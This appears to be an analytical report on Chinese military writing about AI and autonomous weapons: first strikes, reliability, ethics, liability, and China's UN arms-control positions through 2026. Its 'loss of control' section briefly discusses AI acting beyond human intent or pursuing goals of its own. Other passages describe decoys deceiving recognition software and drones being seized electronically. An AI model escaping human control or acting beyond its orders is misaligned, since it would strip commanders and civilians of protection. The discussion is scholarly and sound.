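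China has also shown hardware in public. Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies describes a redesigned stealth drone that China towed through a military parade, and a two-seat version of the J-20 meant to control it remotely. The institute thinks the drone's evolution suggests deployment at scale, but its appearance in a parade is weak evidence of that. The J-20's second seat suggests that the designers expect controlling drones to be too much work for a pilot who is also flying the fighter. Norinco, China's largest state-owned arms maker, has promoted a strike system that reportedly leaves the command to fire to humans. That is the company's description of its own product, and the PLA may apply different rules in a war.

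### Striking first

Several PRC writers think autonomy will favor whoever attacks first, partly because it speeds up decisions. Wang Ronghui pointed out in 2019 that autonomous weapons can also hide in many places beforehand and attack together. Chong Zhiqiang called the ability to strike first the "eternal winning mechanism" of war.

Some also expect AI to make war more likely. Cheap robots reduce the casualties and expense of war, which may tempt a weaker country to fight a stronger one. Others expect restraint because AI weapons could become so destructive, in such an interconnected world, that states would limit them as they have limited nuclear weapons. Pollpeter and Kerrigan present these as opposing groups, but they cite the same 2018 article on ethics, by Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang, for both positions, so at least some of the disagreement may be Zhao and Zhang weighing two considerations.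 Both effects could also occur, since cheap drones could make small wars more common while fear of devastation made large ones rarer.

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from this material that the PLA may seek to strike first with autonomous systems. In their summary, they write that it may seek a first-mover advantage over the United States "during an armed conflict", but in their conclusions they also mention preemption, which could mean starting the conflict. The articles better support the milder claim, because nearly every military wants to make the first effective strike once a war has begun.

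Even the milder version needs evidence beyond the articles. A writer who says that a technology rewards attackers may be recommending an attack or warning about one, and Pollpeter and Kerrigan's source for the general claim about first strikes is again the article on ethics. They also point out that the PLA's strategy of "active defense" already allows for first strikes and possibly preemption, which is much stronger evidence of what the PLA might do. The newspaper articles give a reason AI could make that option more attractive, but they are not independent evidence that the PLA intends to use it.

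Pollpeter and Kerrigan found no discussion of how a first strike might escalate a war, which they noted matched earlier CNA research. But the *PLA Daily* contributor who called military AI a prisoner's dilemma in May 2020, within the survey's dates, had a very similar worry. Takagi found that by 2023 *PLA Daily* writers were warning that unmanned weapons could cause unintended first strikes, and that operations could outpace political leaders and let a crisis escalate out of control. These warnings are about accidents, however, and a military can fear that a machine will fire without orders while still planning to order a first strike itself.

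Decision support carries its own risk of escalation, which is often missed in debates about autonomous weapons. Nouwens warns that if the PLA adopts AI-enabled command, it will be harder to understand how its decisions are formed and what data they are based on. Probasco and colleagues worry about the software that would interpret world events for Chinese leaders. If the United States moved an aircraft carrier as a warning, for example, a program trained on news reports might describe the move as preparation for an attack. Chinese leaders could then order a strike because of the program's mistake, even with full human control over every weapon.

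## Reliability, ethics and loss of control in the Chinese writing

Pollpeter and Kerrigan read articles in which PRC writers acknowledge three weaknesses of military AI. It depends on electricity, networks and command centers, all of which an enemy can attack. It handles corrupted data badly, partly because nobody can fully explain how a deep-learning program reaches its conclusions. It also performs poorly in situations its designers did not expect.

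The evidence for this list is thin. The study's notes cite only three articles for it, and one of these, by Luo Fengqi in *PLA Daily*, supports all three points. (The notes date Luo's article to December 27, 2020, after the survey ended, but its web address gives February 27.) The study gives no count of other articles that raise such problems.

### How a weakness becomes a wrong action

Bombs, hacking or an electromagnetic pulse could cut a system's power or communications links. Often the machine would stop working, which would harm only its owner. It would be worse if the machine kept operating. A drone that loses contact after receiving its orders could bomb a bridge an hour after a ceasefire because the order to turn back never reached it.

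Luo's point about data concerns deep learning, in which a program learns from examples by adjusting millions of internal numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the program classifies one shape as a missile launcher and another as a truck. An enemy who works out what the program responds to can build a decoy that attracts its fire, or disguise a real launcher as something harmless. The operator sees only the program's answer and has little way to check it.

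An army can also corrupt its own data, for example through the inflated readiness reports that worried Lim. Language models are another source of false information, because they can invent facts and state them as fluently as true ones. If such models write operational plans, as some *PLA Daily* contributors hoped in 2023, a plan could show an enemy battalion where there is none.

The writers point out that a program that has mastered Go may still struggle with new situations in combat, where intelligence reports are incomplete and contradict each other. Suppose software has learned to tell warships from fishing boats, and the enemy starts laying mines from fishing boats. The software may ignore those boats. If its operators then tell it to treat fishing boats as hostile, it may sink boats that are only fishing.

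These weaknesses are hard to fix together. A drone that can finish its mission without a radio link is harder to jam, but it relies more on its own recognition software, so decoys and unexpected situations become more dangerous. Bresnick found that some Chinese experts still recommend more autonomy because communications are unreliable.

### Doubts in the technical journals

Bresnick studied sources where technical doubts were more likely to appear. The study covers 130 Chinese journal articles on military AI from 2020 to 2022 and concentrates on the 59 that discuss obstacles to developing or using it. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, and defense industry engineers or researchers wrote another 16.

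These experts share Luo's worries about explanation, deception and unfamiliar situations, but they are more specific about the causes. Authors at the Dalian Naval Academy write that the PLA still keeps some of its data on paper. China has not fought a war in over four decades, so much of its training data comes from exercises, which are smaller and less intense than combat. Data from a real battle would be hard to label correctly for a program to learn from, because enemies hide and deceive, and people may never learn what a particular radar contact was.

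Chinese writers also worry about testing. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and some authors complain that China lacks standards for the tests it can do. They want manufacturers to test each part alone and then in combination, since a drone that flies well by itself may still fail in a swarm.

Bresnick picked the 59 articles because they discuss obstacles, so they overrepresent doubt. Even so, they make up 45 percent of the 130, which is a lot for a technology that Xi has personally promoted. Bresnick also counts many recommendations as signs of a present deficiency, because open criticism of the PLA can damage a career. That is reasonable, though an engineer may ask for better sensors without implying that the current ones are deficient. The doubters generally want China to develop military AI and hope that research will solve the problems.

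Pollpeter and Kerrigan quote a US government commission on AI, which warned that China may not follow the "same rigorous testing and ethical code" as the US military. The journal articles suggest that Chinese experts do care about testing, but their complaints about weak testing standards give the commission's warning some support.

### Ethics

Eleven of the 52 surveyed articles, or 21 percent, raise ethical issues. Pollpeter and Kerrigan report in their introduction that most of the articles call for international norms for these weapons, but their later chapter attributes this view only to "some articles" and cites three, which fits the count better. Of the six articles they cite on the ethical problems themselves, three come from civilian outlets, which supplied only a quarter of the sample. This small sample suggests that the subject may have been easier to raise outside the military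 press.

One fear in the Chinese writing is that autonomous weapons would kill indiscriminately. Writers doubt that a machine can tell soldiers from civilians, and they point out that it has no compassion or guilt to restrain it. Chen Dongheng and Li Xinan also claim that civilians make up a third of those killed by US drone strikes in recent years. Even if that figure is right, human crews flew those drones and fired their missiles, so the example doesn't show that autonomous weapons would do worse.

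Another fear is that people will grow numb to killing. Zhao Yun and Zhang Huang cite research finding that people act more boldly and violently in a virtual world, where they feel neither fear nor pain, and worry that operators will treat war as a video game. This worry applies most clearly to someone steering a drone from a distant base. A drone that selects and attacks the target itself has no operator to become numb, although the general who sends it may find it easier to give the order.

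The worry about numbness also complicates the usual remedy of keeping humans in control. A 2020 *PLA Daily* article calls human control of AI "an intrinsic requirement of the ethics of war". But an operator who approves strikes all day and no longer thinks of the figures on the screen as people protects civilians much less than that phrase suggests.

### Who answers for a wrong strike

Zhao and Zhang list who might be responsible when an autonomous weapon does something terrible: controllers, arms dealers, programmers, buyers, field commanders, maintainers and the weapon itself. Wu Jiaxi and Qiao Pu fear that spreading responsibility so widely will leave nobody feeling guilty.

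In January 2018, Chen Cong made the most definite proposal for assigning responsibility. Chen would hold the developer liable when a system has to act too fast for humans to take part in the decision, as can happen in air defense and similar tasks. When people make decisions as part of a human–machine team, they would answer for the consequences of human error. When AI only supplies data, simulations and predictions, the commander would be responsible.

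Suppose software tells a commander that a radar contact is an incoming missile. The commander has eight seconds to decide, approves the shot and destroys an airliner. On one reading, the commander is responsible because the AI only gave advice. One could equally call this a teamed decision, but then someone has to identify the human error. The software misidentified the aircraft, and the commander's only mistake was to believe it when there was no time to check. One could also argue that the eight-second limit effectively removed the human from the decision, which would make the developer liable.

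All three parts of the scheme therefore fit the same event. They sort cases by the human's formal role, but blame should depend more on what that person could have known and done. The scheme also creates bad incentives, because a developer can escape liability by adding a button for someone to press, and a commander can escape it by letting the machine fire alone. It also omits the officer who switched on the automatic mode near a civilian air route, and whoever designed a procedure that allowed eight seconds for the decision.

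Something similar happened during the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, when a US Patriot air-defense battery shot down a returning British Tornado jet and killed both crew members. The system had classified the jet as a missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

### Three meanings of losing control

People can lose control of a military AI system when an enemy seizes or deceives it, when it malfunctions, or when, with no malfunction or enemy interference, it acts beyond what anyone intended. The surveyed articles are mostly about enemy action and malfunctions.

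The Chinese writers treat seizing control of an opponent's systems as an opportunity as well as a danger. Several expect "cognitive warfare", the shaping of an enemy's perceptions, to include tampering with command software and taking over enemy systems by electronic means. Dong Jianmin cites a drone attack on a Russian air base in Syria, in which Russian troops gained control of six of the 13 drones. Pollpeter and Kerrigan repeat Dong's date of December 2017, but the attack took place on the night of January 5–6, 2018.

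Dong calls the episode a prototype of "attacking the mind and controlling the brain", which overstates what happened. The drones were crude aircraft that flew to preset coordinates by satellite navigation and made almost no decisions of their own. The figure of six also comes from Russia's defense ministry, which had good reason to advertise its electronic warfare. The case shows that drones are vulnerable to interference, but it is weak evidence that anyone could take over a system that makes complex decisions.

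In October 2019, Li Xu argued that commanders at every level must personally make decisions and issue combat orders, and warned that giving machines total autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". This is the closest the survey comes to discussing a machine that acts beyond human intentions. The warning, as summarized in the survey, doesn't explain how the disaster would happen. Li might have meant runaway escalation, mass malfunction or machines turning on people. The rest of the argument is about who should hold authority, so the warning probably shouldn't be read as a theory of rebellious AI.

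Pollpeter and Kerrigan report no writer who worried that AI might pursue goals of its own. This is partly because the articles predate ChatGPT, but the idea was already well known, and in April 2018 Chinese diplomats listed the ability to learn beyond human expectations as a feature of the weapons that worried them. The bigger reason is probably that most of the writers were asking how to win wars with AI. Li Minghai based his prediction about strategic decisions on the "self-evolution" of neural networks, much the same property that the diplomats cited as part of a case for a ban.

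The choice of outlets probably mattered too. Bresnick records a concern in the technical journals that humans may be unable to control AI systems fully, which could endanger society. That is still vague, but it goes further than most of what the newspapers printed. The survey's design may have hidden other examples. None of its research questions concerned machines with goals of their own, and a summary organized by theme could easily have omitted a sentence of concern in an article about swarms. The absence of such examples is therefore weak evidence about what the PLA's researchers think.

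### China's position at the United Nations

Pollpeter and Kerrigan infer from the ethical articles that China is open to dialogue about rules. Some of the best support comes from Yuan Yi, who proposed in *PLA Daily* in 2019 that a major power be the first to promise not to develop highly automated weapons or use them offensively. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, went further in a December 2020 article with John Allen, then president of the Brookings Institution. Fu called for official US–Chinese negotiations and for people to keep some degree of control over these weapons.

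Officially, China asked for much less. In a paper for UN talks in April 2018, it proposed to ban only what Pollpeter and Kerrigan describe as weapons operating with no human control. The paper's definition, as Lawfare quotes it, was even narrower and gave lethal autonomous weapons five features: they can kill, they act without human intervention throughout the task, nobody can stop them once they start, they kill regardless of the target or situation, and they learn in ways that exceed human expectations.

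If a weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, states would give up almost nothing by accepting a ban. A drone that finds and destroys tanks entirely by itself falls outside the definition if it has an off switch, stops learning before it leaves the factory, or attacks only tanks. Few commanders would want a weapon that they could not stop and that attacked indiscriminately, killing even their own soldiers, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks.

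In December 2021, China submitted a position paper to a conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which these talks take place. According to China Daily, the paper said that weapons must remain under human control. China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) gave the details and clarified how the five features apply. It proposed banning weapons that have all five, which it called "unacceptable". "Acceptable" weapons could be highly autonomous but had to stay under human control, and people had to be able to suspend them at any time.

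Many weapons fit neither the acceptable nor the unacceptable category. For example, a drone that can tell a tank from a bus but can't receive a recall order under jamming isn't in the unacceptable category, because it doesn't kill indiscriminately, or in the acceptable one, because nobody can suspend it. A war over Taiwan would probably involve such weapons, and the paper leaves their status unclear.

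The paper also understates the risk of software that only gathers information. It gives reconnaissance drones as an example of autonomy that raises no humanitarian concerns because it is outside the "killing chain", but it also counts observation as part of that chain. If a drone misidentifies a wedding party as a column of troops, the guests are in danger whether a person or a machine fires.

China's position has changed little since then. Gerald Mako's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (Lieber Institute, 2026), a survey of Chinese statements, finds that China kept the five-part test through the 2025 talks. It also finds that China supports a binding treaty only "when conditions are ripe", meaning after countries agree on definitions and scope. In November 2025, 156 states backed a UN resolution urging faster progress toward such a treaty. The United States and Russia voted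 against it, and China abstained.

China has moved further on nuclear weapons. In September 2024 it declined to join 60 countries at a summit in Seoul in promising to keep humans in control of nuclear use, according to GZERO Media's *China's nuclear noncommitment*. On November 16, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima and affirmed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. This was a concession, because China had previously refused to make such a commitment, according to the White House. But the statement covers only that decision, and some experts in Bresnick's study worried about unexplainable AI in early-warning systems, where a false alarm could persuade a human leader to launch.

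The Lima statement did not lead China to accept broader commitments. In February 2026, China and the United States both declined to sign a non-binding declaration on military AI in A Coruña, Spain (Capacity, *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, 2026). The declaration called for human oversight of AI-enabled weapons, clear chains of command and risk assessments. Pollpeter and Kerrigan were right to expect that China would talk, but it has accepted very few limits so far.

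The Geneva conference of November 2026 did not force China to choose. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed, according to a Reuters story in The News International, *'Killer robots'* (2026). Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that on the last night Russia would not accept the word "negotiate" in the text, so it became "elaborate", and a reference to prohibitions and restrictions was dropped. On November 21 the conference agreed to develop new rules within two years but left open whether they will be binding.

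The convention works by consensus, so all 128 parties must agree (Bot Mutiny, *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva*, 2026). While Russia and the United States hold out, China can keep supporting a treaty in principle without having to decide whether it would accept one.
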